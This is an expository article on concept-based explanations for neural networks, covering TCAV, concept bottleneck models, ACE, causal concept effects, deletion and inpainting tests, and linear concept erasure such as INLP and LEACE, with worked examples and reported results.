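# Do concept-based explanations show what a model uses? Evidence from concept removal and shortcut features

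## Concepts, shortcuts and the difference between encoding and using

A concept-based explanation accounts for a machine-learning model's output in terms of properties that a person can name, such as stripes, a beak or slow service in a restaurant. Most of the methods come from work on image models, where the older alternative is a heatmap of the pixels that affected a prediction. A heatmap shows which part of the picture mattered, but the viewer has to guess which property of that part was important. A concept-based explanation gives a number for how much each named property matters, such as how much stripes or grass matter to a prediction of "zebra".

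An explanation method can list a concept as a reason for a model's output even when the model barely uses it. *Explaining Classifiers with Causal Concept Effect (CaCE)* (Goyal, Feder and colleagues, 2019) illustrates this with a hypothetical model trained on photographs in which cars and bicycles often appear together, with a correlation of 0.8. The photographs are still varied enough for the model to learn to recognise a bicycle without relying on the car, so removing the cars from the bicycle pictures would hardly change its output for "bicycle". Many explanation methods would nevertheless give "car" as a reason for the bicycle label, because the two occur together in the training data. The paper proposes measuring how the output changes when a concept is added or removed and everything else stays the same.

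### Classifiers, activations and shortcuts

The model in the example is a classifier, a function that takes an input and returns a score for each of a fixed set of classes. A neural network computes these scores in layers. Each layer turns the list of numbers it receives into a new list, and the numbers in these lists are the network's internal activations. At any given layer, a photograph is therefore a point in a space with one dimension for each number in the layer's list. Some directions in that space may correspond to things a person would recognise, such as "more striped". Ordinary training doesn't ensure this, because it only adjusts the network until the correct class gets a high score, regardless of how the network computes it.

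A concept label is a separate annotation in which a person marks whether a picture contains a concept, such as stripes. Ordinary training does not use these labels. People use them afterwards to explain the model, and the labelled pictures need not be the ones the model trained on.

Training rewards a model for right answers however it reaches them, so models sometimes learn shortcuts. *Shortcut Learning in Deep Neural Networks* (Geirhos, Jacobsen and colleagues, 2020) defines shortcuts as decision rules that do well on standard benchmarks but fail under more challenging conditions. One of its examples is a classifier that recognises cows well on grass but not elsewhere. Another is a pneumonia detector that did well on X-rays from several hospitals but poorly on scans from new ones. It had learned to identify the hospital, for instance from a metal token on the scan, and combined this with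 how common pneumonia was there.

A toy experiment by Geirhos and colleagues shows why shortcuts escape notice. They trained a small network to tell stars from moons. In the training pictures, the stars were always at the top right or bottom left, and the moons at the top left or bottom right. The network could solve this task in at least three ways. It could use shape, the number of white pixels (the moons are smaller), or position. All three rules also work on a test set made in the same way, so accuracy on that set can't be used to tell which rule the network learned. When Geirhos and colleagues moved the shapes around, accuracy dropped to guessing because the network had learned position.

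They also distinguish the opportunity for a shortcut, which lies in the data, from the rule the model learns. In Goyal's cars example, the data made a shortcut possible, but the classifier did not use it. A strong correlation between a concept and a label is therefore a reason to check whether the model uses the concept, but not evidence enough to conclude that it does.

### Four questions about a concept

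Discussions of these methods tend to run together four questions:

- Is the concept in the input?
- Is it encoded, meaning that one can read it off the model's activations?
- Is it used, meaning that changing it changes the output?
- Is it a good reason for the prediction?

For the cars in the bicycle pictures the answers are yes, very probably yes, no, and no.

Annotators judge whether a concept is in the input, but their labels can mislead. In *Concept Bottleneck Models*, Koh, Nguyen and colleagues (2020) used a well-known set of bird photographs with noisy attribute labels, which they cleaned by majority vote within each species. If annotators had marked more than half of the crows as having black wings, every crow was given that label. Such a label describes the species and gives little information about whether the wings are visible in a particular photograph.

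To find out whether a model encodes a concept, researchers usually train a probe, a small and often linear classifier that tries to predict the concept from the model's activations. High accuracy shows that the activations contain information about the concept. It does not show that the model uses that information, although a good deal of early work drew that conclusion. Ravichander, Belinkov and Hovy (2020) tested this inference in *Probing the Probing Paradigm*. They trained models to judge whether one sentence follows from another, using only pairs in which both main verbs were in the past tense. Tense could not help with this task because it never varied. A probe on their simplest model still recovered tense from new sentences with 82.2% accuracy, where guessing gives 50%. Accuracy was 82.4% when the same model was trained on an equal amount of data with mixed tenses. Much of the information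 seems to have come from the word vectors that the models started with, since probe accuracy for tense fell to about 60% when the simplest model started with random vectors instead.

In *Amnesic Probing*, Elazar, Ravfogel and colleagues (2020) tested whether a model uses information by deleting it. They took BERT, a language model that predicts words from their context, and fitted a linear probe for a grammatical property. They then removed the directions the probe had found from the activations, and repeated this until no linear probe could beat always guessing the most common answer. Removing fine-grained part-of-speech information in this way cut the model's word-prediction accuracy from 94.1% to 12.3%. The procedure had removed 585 directions, and removing that many would lower accuracy whatever they encoded. But removing 585 random directions left accuracy at 56.5%, so the part-of-speech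 information did matter. A probe could also find the beginnings of phrases with 85% accuracy, against 59% for guessing, yet the model predicted words slightly better after this information was removed (94.2%) than before (94.0%).

In a second version of the experiment, however, with the target word hidden as it is during BERT's training, removing phrase beginnings lowered accuracy by 0.8 of a percentage point. Elazar and colleagues also suggest that BERT may use phrase boundaries in earlier layers and no longer use them by the last. A finding that a concept is not used therefore applies only to one stage of one model doing one task. It is safer to infer that a model does not use a concept at a layer that does not contain it, although a linear probe can miss information that is encoded nonlinearly.

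*Decodability is Not Causality* (2026) found the same gap in a much newer model, the language model Gemma-2-9B-Instruct. The study examined a probe that separates true statements from false ones. It split the model's activations into many small components, called features, and compared the features the probe weighted heavily with those the model's own answer was sensitive to. The two rankings overlapped by only about 12%. Deleting features that ranked high on both flipped up to 27% of the model's answers, compared with 6% for features that ranked high only for the probe and 1% for random features.

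Most of the literature on concepts calls information "encoded" if a probe can find it. *Causality is Key for Interpretability Claims to Generalise* (2026) calls such information "decodable" and reserves "encoded" for information that the model uses.

No measurement on a model can settle whether its reasons are good. In an example from Koh and colleagues, a swollen knee may be an excellent predictor of arthritis even if causing a knee to swell would never give anyone arthritis. A model that uses swelling may therefore make accurate predictions, but whether a doctor should accept swelling as the ground for a severity grade depends on medicine and on where the model will be used next. Geirhos and colleagues make a similar point about shortcuts, that which rule counts as the intended one depends on who is judging.

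### TCAV: a direction for each concept

Some concept-based methods make the concepts part of the prediction, while others use them only to analyse a trained model. Methods also differ in whether people supply the concepts or an algorithm finds them. *Interpretability Beyond Feature Attribution* (Kim, Wattenberg and colleagues, 2017) introduced TCAV (Testing with Concept Activation Vectors), the most influential method for analysing a trained model with concepts that people supply.

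The user collects pictures that show the concept, say striped objects, and a set of random pictures. The network processes both sets, and the user records the activations at one chosen layer. A linear classifier then learns to separate the striped pictures from the random ones. The boundary it draws is flat, and the vector at right angles to that boundary, pointing to the striped side, is the concept activation vector, or CAV. To see whether stripes matter for "zebra", one takes a zebra photograph, nudges its activations very slightly along the CAV, and notes whether the zebra score rises or falls. The rate of change is a directional derivative:

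$$S(x) = \nabla h(a(x)) \cdot v$$

Here $a(x)$ stands for the activations of picture $x$ at the chosen layer, $h$ for the rest of the network up to the zebra score, and $v$ for the CAV. The gradient $\nabla h$ lists how fast the zebra score changes with each activation. The TCAV score is the share of zebra pictures for which $S(x)$ is positive:

$$\text{TCAV} = \frac{\text{number of zebra pictures with } S(x) > 0}{\text{number of zebra pictures}}$$

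Suppose a layer has only three activations, and the CAV is (0.6, 0.8, 0) for stripes and (0, 0, 1) for grass.

| Zebra picture | Gradient of the zebra score | S for stripes | S for grass |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | (2, 1, 0.02) | 2.0 | 0.02 |
| 2 | (1, 1, 0.01) | 1.4 | 0.01 |
| 3 | (1, 0.5, 0.03) | 1.0 | 0.03 |
| 4 | (2, 0, 0.01) | 1.2 | 0.01 |
| 5 | (1, −1, 0.02) | −0.2 | 0.02 |

Stripes get a TCAV score of 4/5, or 0.8. Grass gets 5/5, or 1.0, although a step towards "grass" moves the zebra score on average only one-sixtieth as much as a step towards "striped". This is possible because the TCAV score measures how often a step towards a concept raises the zebra score and ignores the size of the change. Kim and colleagues point this out and note that one could use a different metric.

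A score of 0.5 means that moving toward the concept raises the model's output for the class on about as many pictures as it lowers it, and random directions often score near 0.5. Every direction has an opposite that reverses all the signs, so the average score over random directions is 0.5. A single random direction can still score far from 0.5. If the chosen layer feeds straight into a linear readout, the gradient is the same for every picture, so every direction scores 0 or 1. Kim and colleagues therefore refit the CAV many times, typically 500, against different batches of random pictures, and keep a concept only if its scores differ significantly from 0.5.

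With fewer runs, the result can vary. Wenkmann and Garreau (2025), in *On The Variability of Concept Activation Vectors*, warn that a user may get 0.7 in one run and 0.5 in the next. Schnoor, Said and colleagues (2026) explain in *α-TCAV* that adding pictures makes the CAV more stable, but where the true sensitivity is close to zero, a tiny disturbance can still flip the sign. They propose replacing each picture's yes-or-no value with a graded one.

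Repeated runs guard against noise, but not against bicycles appearing in the pictures used to define "car". Suppose that one activation rises with cars and another with bicycles, and that the bicycle score depends only on the second, so its gradient is (0, 1). Suppose also that the pictures collected to illustrate "car" contain more bicycles than the random pictures do. One common way to compute a CAV is to subtract the average activations of the random pictures from the average of the concept pictures. Here, that gives a vector that points partly towards bicycles, perhaps (0.8, 0.6). The directional derivative is then 0.6 for every picture, so the TCAV score for "car" is 1.0, even though the bicycle score does not depend on the car activation. *Explaining Explainability* (Nicolson, Schut and colleagues, 2024) calls such a vector entangled, and gives the example of a vector labelled "striped"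 that may represent both "striped" and "red".

According to Schnoor and colleagues, the accuracy of the linear classifier shows whether the network encodes the concept, and the directional derivative is meant to show whether the network uses it. Strictly, the derivative shows only that the output responds to a tiny change in the activations along a certain direction at a certain layer. To conclude that the model uses stripes, one must also assume that the direction represents only stripes, and that the tiny change resembles the difference between a picture with stripes and one without.

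### Concept bottleneck models

Koh and colleagues instead built the concepts into the model. In a concept bottleneck model, one function, $g$, maps the input to a short list of concept values, and a second, $f$, maps that list to the label, so the prediction is $f(g(x))$. For knee X-rays, the list held ten clinical variables, such as bone spurs and the narrowing of the joint space, and the label was a four-level grade of arthritis. For the birds, it held 112 attributes, and the label was one of 200 species. Training needs concept labels as well as class labels. Accuracy was only slightly lower on the birds, where the best bottleneck model got 19.9% wrong, against 17.5% for an ordinary network. On the X-rays, it did slightly better than the ordinary one.

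Such a model lets a radiologist overwrite a value. If the model has mistaken a blemish on the film for a bone spur, she can set the spur to zero and see how the grade changes. The model's design settles the question of use for the predicted values, because $f$ receives no information about the X-ray except those ten numbers. Koh and colleagues note that the intervention acts on the predicted concept inside the model, not on the concept in reality. To check whether the number labelled "bone spur" responds to bone spurs, they measure how accurately $g$ predicts the concepts on held-out pictures. They add that a model which has learned spurious correlations can pass this check if the held-out set is skewed in the same way. The problem of the cars and bicycles then occurs a step earlier, in $g$, because a value labelled "car" may be responding to bicycles.

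Few datasets have the labels that this training needs. Yuksekgonul, Wang and Zou (2022), in *Post-hoc Concept Bottleneck Models*, start from an already trained network and freeze it. They compute a CAV for each concept from a separate labelled collection, using 50 pairs of pictures per concept. Projecting a new picture's activations onto each CAV gives one number per concept, and a sparse linear model predicts the class from these numbers. Its weights serve as the explanation. On one set of skin-lesion images, a model with eight concepts scored 0.947, close to the original network's 0.963, on a scale where 1 is perfect. On CIFAR-100, a set of everyday photographs in a hundred classes, a model with 170 concepts reached only 52% accuracy, against the original network's 70%. For such cases, Yuksekgonul and colleagues add a second component that uses the raw activations to recover the lost accuracy,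 but this means predictions can again depend on information outside the concepts.

People often use these models to explain the network underneath. *Hide and Seek* (Tokas, Nair and colleagues, 2026) describes the post-hoc bottleneck as a surrogate that learns to mimic a black box, and whose final weights are read as the importance of each concept to the black box. The original method fits the linear model to the correct labels rather than the frozen network's outputs, so it does not quite mimic the network, though one can fit it to the outputs instead. Either way, the weights describe the linear model by construction, and they describe the frozen network only to the extent that the two reach their answers in the same way.

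High accuracy is weak evidence that the scores in a post-hoc concept bottleneck model encode the concepts they are named after. *On the Faithfulness of Post-Hoc Concept Bottleneck Models* (Schmalwasser, Blunk and colleagues, 2026) replaced the concept vectors with random ones, and the resulting models still reached competitive accuracy. With enough random projections, the distances between activations are nearly preserved, so the classifier on top can in effect recover the original activations.

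### Concepts found without labels

TCAV and bottleneck models can only score concepts that somebody thought to include. If the bicycle classifier relied on helmets and nobody had collected pictures of helmets, neither method would report it. *Towards Automatic Concept-based Explanations* (Ghorbani, Zou and colleagues, 2019) presents Automated Concept-based Explanation (ACE), which looks for concepts in the pictures themselves. ACE cuts each picture of a class into segments at three levels of detail to capture textures, parts and whole objects. It resizes each segment, passes it through the network, and groups segments with similar activations, dropping outliers. Each remaining group counts as a concept. People then look at the groups and name them. When Ghorbani and colleagues asked 30 participants to describe such groups in one word, an average of 56% chose the same word or a synonym.

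By construction, ACE shows only that the patches it finds recur in pictures of the class and that the network represents them alike. It measures importance with the TCAV score, so it shares TCAV's trouble with things that occur together. Ghorbani and colleagues define an important concept as one whose presence is necessary for the correct prediction. That is a claim about use, but the TCAV score is a share of positive derivatives, which does not measure necessity. In a widely used image classifier, ACE ranked the players' jerseys above the ball for the class "basketball". They looked through 50 of the training pictures and found a jersey in 48, so the network could easily have learned to use the jersey as a shortcut. Testing whether it did would require removing the jersey and seeing whether the prediction changes.

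## What removing a concept can and cannot show

A researcher can test whether the network uses the jersey by editing the jersey out of a basketball picture and running the network again. The removal effect is the network's output on the original picture minus its output on the edited one. If the probability of "basketball" falls from 0.90 to 0.30, the removal effect is 0.60. How to interpret that number depends on what other evidence of basketball the picture contains and what else the edit changed.

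### The causal concept effect

A removal effect describes one input. To describe a model's behaviour on a whole dataset, Goyal and colleagues define the causal concept effect of a concept $C$ on a classifier $f$:

$$\text{CaCE} = E[f(x) \mid do(C=1)] - E[f(x) \mid do(C=0)]$$

Here $E$ is an average over inputs. The notation $do(C=1)$, from causal inference, means setting the concept to "present" in every input, whatever the input would otherwise have contained, and $do(C=0)$ means setting it to "absent". If an experimenter can make two versions of every picture, one with the concept and one without, the causal concept effect is the average difference in output between the versions.

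The plain difference $E[f(x) \mid C=1] - E[f(x) \mid C=0]$ compares pictures that already have the concept with pictures that lack it. This is much easier than editing pictures, but the two groups also differ in everything that tends to accompany the concept. If pictures with cars contain more bicycles, a bicycle classifier will score higher on them even if the cars themselves don't affect its output. Statisticians often adjust for such accompanying factors, but Goyal and colleagues doubt that anyone could list them all for natural photographs. They therefore look for ways to carry out the intervention, or at least to approximate it.

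The definition assumes that one concept can change while all the others stay fixed. This fails for concepts that exclude each other. For example, adding night to a picture removes the daylight. A milder version of the problem occurs in *Reactive Model Correction*, where Bareeva, Dreyer and colleagues pasted a green box into computer-generated pictures of birds. In one example the box hides much of the beak, so the pictures with and without the box differ in two concepts.

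It is sometimes unclear what should stay fixed when a concept is changed. To measure the effect of "male" on a classifier for "doctor", Goyal and colleagues would ideally replace each male doctor with a woman in the same clothes and position. Someone who considers clothing part of the concept would make a different edit and might measure a different effect. The effect also depends on how the concept is added to the image. Pasting one cut-out car into every street scene differs from adding cars as they really occur, in traffic and at the kerb, and a model may respond to only one of these changes.

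### Two models that one removal cannot tell apart

A model can rely on a concept and still show almost no removal effect, because another cue can take the concept's place. Suppose that a concept $c$ and a shortcut $s$ are each either present (1) or absent (0), and that two models turn them into a logit, a score that the function $1/(1+e^{-\text{logit}})$ converts into a probability:

- Model A has the logit $-3 + 8c + 8s$.
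- Model B has the logit $-3 + 16s$.

Model A uses both cues and model B ignores the concept.

| Cues in the input | Probability from A | Probability from B |
|---|---|---|
| Concept and shortcut | 1.000 | 1.000 |
| Shortcut only | 0.993 | 1.000 |
| Concept only | 0.993 | 0.047 |
| Neither | 0.047 | 0.047 |

When an input has both cues, removing the concept lowers A's probability by about 0.007 and B's by 0. Few experiments with real pictures are precise enough to detect this difference. Removing both cues doesn't distinguish the models either, because it lowers each model's probability by about 0.95. Removing only the shortcut does distinguish them, since A then gives a probability of 0.993 and B gives 0.047.

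Looking at logits would also help in this example. Removing the concept lowers A's logit from 13 to 5, but the probability barely changes because it is close to 1 in both cases. But a model with the logit $-3 + 16\max(c, s)$ gives 13 whenever either cue is present. Removing the concept from an input with both cues then changes neither the logit nor the probability, although the concept alone is enough for a probability of almost 1.

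The same models show how misleading the plain difference can be. Suppose that half the inputs in a dataset have the concept, and that the shortcut matches the concept in 90% of the inputs. Model B's average output is then 0.90 on inputs with the concept and 0.14 on inputs without it. The plain difference is 0.76, even though B does not use the concept and the causal concept effect is 0.

Model A's causal concept effect is 0.48, because half the inputs lack the shortcut, and on those the concept raises the probability by 0.946. On inputs where 95% have the shortcut, A's causal concept effect is 0.05. The model is the same in both cases, so any report of a causal concept effect should describe the inputs it averages over.

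If several inputs carry the same information, accuracy may not fall until all of them are removed. *A Benchmark for Interpretability Methods in Deep Neural Networks* (Hooker, Erhan and colleagues, 2018) therefore removes 10%, 30%, 50%, 70% and 90% of the pixels in turn and looks for the point at which accuracy drops. The equivalent for concepts is to remove them both singly and together, which only works for cues the experimenter knows about.

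### Ways to take a concept out of a picture

The simplest edit paints over the object in one colour, usually black, grey or the dataset's average colour. A convolutional network, which slides small filters across a grid of pixels, needs a value at every position, so pixels can't simply be left out. Jain, Salman and colleagues (2022), in *Missingness Bias in Model Debugging*, blacked out small square patches in photographs and showed them to ResNet-50, a widely used convolutional network. It classified a flatworm as a crossword puzzle, a jigsaw puzzle or a cliff dwelling, depending on which patches were blacked out. Its predictions changed quickly even when the least relevant patches were blacked out first. Once a quarter of a picture was black, the predicted classes were largely unrelated to what remained visible. A fall in the score for "flatworm" after such an edit may therefore come from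 the black squares rather than the loss of the worm.

Constant fills also leave information behind. A grey hole in the shape of a bicycle still suggests a bicycle, and *How to Explain your Unexplainable Video Anomaly Detector* (2026) credits an evaluation method called ROAD with showing that the shape of a deleted region gives away information about the class. A fill also has no effect where it matches the original colour, as when black tyres are painted black. *Back to the Baseline* (Picard, Boissin and colleagues, 2025) shows this problem mathematically. In a linear model, a pixel with value $x$ and weight $w$ contributes $wx$ to the output. Setting the pixel to zero changes the output by $wx$, but adding random noise between 0 and 1 changes it by $w/2$ on average. A pixel that is already zero therefore looks irrelevant under the first method but may look very important under the second.

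Blurring a region keeps its average colour and rough layout. It can remove stripes or lettering, but snow stays white and grass stays green, so it may barely affect a concept that consists of colour. However, a blurred patch looks more like something a camera might produce than a black square does. Jain and colleagues list blurring, random colours and noise among the common substitutes for a missing region, and find no clear justification for any of them.

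Picard and colleagues looked for a fill that removes information without making the picture unlike the network's training data. They compared 11, including noise, single colours, local averages, shuffled pixels and filters that keep only some of the picture's spatial frequencies. They used the drop in the network's scores to measure how much information each fill removed, and the distance to the nearest training picture, in the network's activations, to measure how unusual the filled picture was. The fills that removed more information also pushed pictures further from the training data. With most fills, the network made confident predictions even on pictures made entirely of fill.

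Inpainting uses a generative model to fill the deleted region with content that matches its surroundings. The result can look like an ordinary photograph, but the inpainting model may restore the cue that was deleted. Picard and colleagues give the example of a classifier that tells huskies from wolves by the snow in the background. If one deletes a patch of snow, the inpainting model fills the gap with snow because snow surrounds it. The classifier's output stays the same, which wrongly suggests that it doesn't use snow. If one deletes the animal instead, the inpainting model replaces it with more snow. The output may then change because of the added snow, although the classifier never used the animal. Inpainting is safer for a small object on a background that the classifier ignores, but the experimenter often doesn't know in advance what the classifier ignores.

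A generated counterfactual replaces the whole picture. Goyal and colleagues train a conditional variational autoencoder, a network that compresses a picture into a short code and then redraws it from the code together with a class label and a concept label. In one version of the method, they generate two pictures from the same code, one with the concept switched on and one with it switched off. The generator's general flaws appear in both pictures and should partly cancel out. But the generator learned from the same skewed data as the classifier, so it may also draw a car whenever the bicycle label is switched on. Goyal and colleagues expect the method to reduce this confounding but probably not remove it, and they check it against datasets in which they control the concept exactly.

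Newer generators have the same weakness. In *Post-Hoc Concept Disentanglement*, Erogullari, Lapuschkin and colleagues (2025) edited faces with a diffusion autoencoder, which redraws a face from an internal code. They shifted the code along a concept activation vector for "wearing a necktie". The new faces had neckties, but some had also gained moustaches and glasses, which often appear with neckties in the training photographs. If a classifier's output changed after such an edit, it would be unclear which addition had caused the change.

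### The case against deletion tests, and the replies

Some researchers think these problems rule out deletion as a test of explanations. Kumar and Ahuja (2025), in *Measuring the (Un)Faithfulness of Concept-Based Explanations*, reviewed earlier tests of methods that, like ACE, find their own concepts. Almost every study deleted concepts differently. ACE painted them grey, another method inpainted them, and others zeroed either the concept inside the network or the weights associated with it.

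Kumar and Ahuja object that nobody knows how to delete a concept completely without affecting others, and that the edited input or activations may be unlike anything that occurred in training. A highly nonlinear model can behave unpredictably in such cases, so its output may not show how it treats ordinary inputs. They cite work in which researchers deliberately changed a model's behaviour on unrealistic inputs, so that explanation methods using such inputs missed the undesirable features the model relied on for realistic ones. Kumar and Ahuja therefore avoid deletion and check explanations by how well a simple calculation reproduces the model's outputs from them.

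Their objection about strange inputs is strong against grey boxes and zeroed activations but weak against edited pictures that could have come from the training data. Their other objection, that an edit may remove too little or too much, applies even when the picture looks perfect, as the snow and necktie examples show.

One response is to repeat the test with several fills and trust only the results that hold for all of them. Jain and colleagues tried eight fill colours with LIME, a method that explains a prediction by switching regions of the picture off and on. For ResNet-50, the regions ranked most important agreed across colours hardly more than randomly chosen regions would have. The problem also occurs in text, where words can be deleted or replaced. *ICE* (2026) measured the faithfulness of explanations for language models and found gaps of up to 44 percentage points between ways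 of removing words. It warns that natural-looking replacement words may preserve some of the signal, much as an image fill can put back the snow that was removed. Agreement between fills is reassuring only if the fills have different faults, and black, grey and noise fills all leave the same outline around the removed region.

Picard and colleagues propose a fill made for each model. They optimise an image until the activations in the model's second-to-last layer are close to zero, so that the image carries no information for that model. This fill balanced removing information with staying close to the training data better than the other fills did. It also looks very different across models, so two models tested this way don't receive the same edited pictures.

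Another response is to delete an equally large area elsewhere and compare the effects. Suppose covering a bandage lowers the score for "benign" by 0.30, and covering patches of plain skin of the same size and shape lowers it by 0.28 on average. Then only 0.02 of the drop is due to the bandage itself. This control often changes the conclusion. In Jain and colleagues' test, deleting the regions that LIME ranked highest for ResNet-50 changed the predictions about as quickly as deleting random regions. *ICE* found that explanations did worse than a random baseline in 18 of 56 English set-ups that deleted words.

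Some models allow more realistic removal. A vision transformer cuts a picture into patches and processes them as a set, so the experimenter can leave some out. When Jain and colleagues did this, the transformer either kept its prediction or moved to a related class, such as "sea slug" for the flatworm. LIME's explanations for the transformer also passed the comparison with random regions. Because the method removes whole patches, it works better for a bandage than for a texture that runs across the picture.

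Removing part of an image can lower a model's accuracy simply because the result looks unfamiliar. Retraining is the response to this problem that takes the most computation. Hooker and colleagues replaced a random 90% of the pixels in each photograph with the average colour. The accuracy of a ResNet-50 trained on the original photographs fell from 76.7% to 0.5%, but a new ResNet-50 trained on photographs altered the same way reached 63.5%. Most of the drop therefore came from the pictures' unfamiliar look rather than missing information. Their method, Remove And Retrain (ROAR), deletes the pixels that an explanation calls important from both the training and the test pictures, trains new models, and measures how much accuracy falls.

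But retraining produces a different model from the one that needed explaining, as Hooker and colleagues acknowledge. Model B did not use the concept $c$. If we remove the shortcut $s$ from all of B's training data and train again, the new model will probably learn $c$ and do well. This result shows that the data contain a usable concept, but not whether B used it.

A small demonstration by Hooker and colleagues shows the same gap, although they offer it as an argument for retraining. They made artificial data with 16 inputs, only four of which carried information about the label, and deleted the other 12 first. Accuracy fell quickly without retraining, but with retraining it held until they began deleting the informative inputs. Hooker and colleagues treat the early fall as an error of the test. However, their data contain a random disturbance shared by all 16 inputs, and a linear model can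 use the 12 "uninformative" inputs to estimate this disturbance and subtract it from the other four. The fall without retraining therefore probably reflected the original model's actual reliance on those 12 inputs.

Retraining also introduces a bias. *On Pitfalls of RemOve-And-Retrain* (2023) found that ROAR and the related ROAD favour blurry importance maps. Retraining is the right way to find out which information a task requires. A realistic edit with a matched control comes closer to showing what an existing model uses, though doubts remain about whether the edit changed only the intended concept.

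### Erasing a direction in the activations

Many concepts have no region to paint over. The tense of a sentence or the gender of its writer is spread over the whole text, and often nobody knows which words to change. Researchers then remove the concept from the model's activations. If $v$ is a vector of length 1 that points in the concept's direction, the simplest method subtracts from the activations $a$ whatever part lies along it:

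$$a' = a - (v \cdot a)\,v$$

In amnesic probing, Elazar and colleagues use iterative nullspace projection (INLP) to remove every direction that a series of linear probes finds.

Elazar and colleagues compare each drop in accuracy with the drop from removing the same number of random directions. For grammatical roles such as subject and object, the two drops were similar, so the comparison showed little about whether BERT uses these roles. INLP removed 738 directions, which lowered BERT's accuracy at predicting words from 94.1% to 7.1%, but removing 738 random directions lowered it to 12.3%. The result was much clearer for coarse parts of speech, such as noun and verb, where removing 264 directions lowered accuracy to 61.9%, compared with 89.7% for 264 random directions.

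Accuracy could also drop after a removal because the model lost something that merely correlates with the concept. To check for this, Elazar and colleagues give the correct concept labels back to the model, retrain its final step, and see whether accuracy recovers. It returned to 92.7% for fine-grained parts of speech but only to 73.8% for grammatical roles, so the procedure had removed more than the roles. Recovery doesn't prove that only the concept was removed, since they note that a model with the correct labels may be able to make up for the loss of something unrelated.

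Dobrzeniecka, Fokkens and Sommerauer (2025), in *Improving Causal Interventions in Amnesic Probing with Mean Projection or LEACE*, repeated three of these experiments with INLP and two methods that change the activations less. For each value of the concept, mean projection removes the direction between the average activations of examples with that value and the average of all the others. LEACE (least-squares concept erasure) makes the smallest change to the activations that prevents any linear probe from predicting the concept. The table shows BERT's accuracy in per cent after each removal, then after removing the same number of random directions. Without any removal, its accuracy was 94.1%.

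| Property removed | INLP / random | Mean projection / random | LEACE / random |
|---|---|---|---|
| Grammatical role | 8.7 / 4.7 | 79.5 / 94.0 | 86.8 / 93.7 |
| Fine part of speech | 14.6 / 4.9 | 65.4 / 93.9 | 71.0 / 94.0 |
| Coarse part of speech | 73.0 / 90.2 | 86.9 / 94.1 | 90.2 / 94.0 |

In two of the three cases, INLP did less harm than random removal, so those results give no evidence that BERT uses the property. For fine parts of speech, this reverses the original finding. The new run removed 765 directions, compared with 585 in Elazar and colleagues' run. BERT's activations have only 768 dimensions, so removing that many random directions left almost nothing. Mean projection and LEACE removed at most 45 directions and did more harm than random removal every time. Their results support the claim that BERT uses parts of speech, but performance fell by only 23 to 29 percentage points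 when they removed the fine ones, compared with about 80 for INLP. The size of a removal effect in activations can therefore depend more on the erasure method than on the concept.

Even a perfect linear eraser leaves information behind. *Nonlinear Concept Erasure* (2025) notes that nonlinear predictors can still recover a concept after linear removal, and calls nonlinear erasure largely an open problem. *Operational Abstractions of Neural Network Concepts via Topological Representations* (2026) trained separate linear probes within each class of the main task and found that they could recover the concept from some representations where it was well hidden overall. The later layers of a network are nonlinear, so they may recover the concept in the same way. When Elazar and colleagues removed coarse parts of speech from one of BERT's first seven layers, with the words visible to the model, probes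 on the layers above were only 6 to 13 percentage points less accurate than usual.

### Why an eraser can remove the wrong thing

A harder objection to amnesic probing is that the probe may find the wrong direction. Kumar, Tan and Sharma (2022), in *Probing Classifiers are Unreliable for Concept Removal and Detection*, prove that this can happen even when some activations depend only on the concept, others depend only on the main task, and the concept activations alone predict the concept perfectly. These conditions favour the probe, because it doesn't need the task activations. But common training methods look for the boundary that leaves the widest gap between examples with and without the concept. If the task activations happen to separate the few examples closest to the boundary, using those activations widens the gap, so the trained probe relies partly on them.

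Take a model with one task activation $t$ and one concept activation $p$, which answers "yes" whenever $t$ is positive and ignores $p$. A correct probe for the concept would point along $(0, 1)$. Suppose that the trained probe points along $(0.6, 0.8)$ instead. Erasing that direction turns the task activation into

$$t' = 0.64\,t - 0.48\,p$$

Before erasure, the model answered "yes" to two inputs with $t = 1$, one with $p = 2$ and one with $p = -2$. After erasure, their task activations are $-0.32$ and $1.6$, so the first now gets "no". Erasure has made the model depend on a concept it previously ignored. Its accuracy also falls, which someone using amnesic probing would take as evidence that the model had used the concept before erasure.

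Kumar and colleagues then tried this on real classifiers. They trained each one only on examples with a single value of the concept, so that the concept couldn't help it, and then applied INLP. One classifier judged whether a sentence contradicts another, and the concept was the presence of negation words such as "nobody" and "never". Its accuracy fell to chance whenever negation and contradiction were at all correlated in the data used for the erasure. On two sets of tweets, where the concepts were the writer's gender and race, accuracy fell below 60%. Stopping the erasure early did not solve the problem. Another test used artificial sentences, with length as the irrelevant concept. In one of the more correlated datasets, at the point where accuracy began to drop, changing the length moved the predicted probability by about 25 percentage points, more than it had before any erasure.

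The random-direction control does not protect against this error. In a space with hundreds of dimensions, removing a random direction barely changes the task activation, while removing the tilted probe's direction changes it much more, so the damage looks specific to the concept. Giving the model back the concept labels helps only partly, because labels that correlate with the task can restore some accuracy by themselves. Kumar and colleagues recommend a more direct check, running the eraser on a model known to ignore the concept to see whether it damages that model.

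The objection applies mainly to positive findings, where erasing a concept lowers a model's performance. When erasure doesn't lower performance, as with phrase boundaries in BERT's last layer, damage to neighbouring information can't explain the result. But nonlinear traces of the concept may still have survived, or the model may have used another cue instead, as in model A.

Gentler erasure methods reduce this problem but don't eliminate it. If the concept and the task are correlated, the average task activation differs between examples with and without the concept, so the direction that mean projection removes also includes some task information. According to *Preserving Task-Relevant Information Under Linear Concept Removal* (2025), earlier work suggests that linear methods in general remove task-relevant information along with the concept.

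Part of this loss is unavoidable, because fully preserving a quantity that depends on the concept would also preserve information about the concept. *Principled Nonlinear Concept Erasure and Steering* (2026) reports a simulation in which one quantity depends increasingly on the concept while others stay independent of it. After a nonlinear erasure, the independent quantities remained almost perfectly recoverable, but the dependent one became harder to recover as its dependence on the concept increased.

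### Damage to neighbouring concepts

Erasing one concept can harm another when their directions overlap. *Hidden not Deleted* (2026) considers two directions of length 1 whose overlap, the cosine of the angle between them, is $\rho$. Erasing one shrinks the other to a length of $\sqrt{1-\rho^2}$, which is 80% of its original length for an overlap of 0.6 and only 44% for 0.9. A slanted projection can remove the first direction and leave the second intact, but it must stretch some activations by a factor of at least $1/\sqrt{1-\rho^2}$, which is 2.3 for an overlap of 0.9. This stretching may produce activations unlike any the model has processed before.

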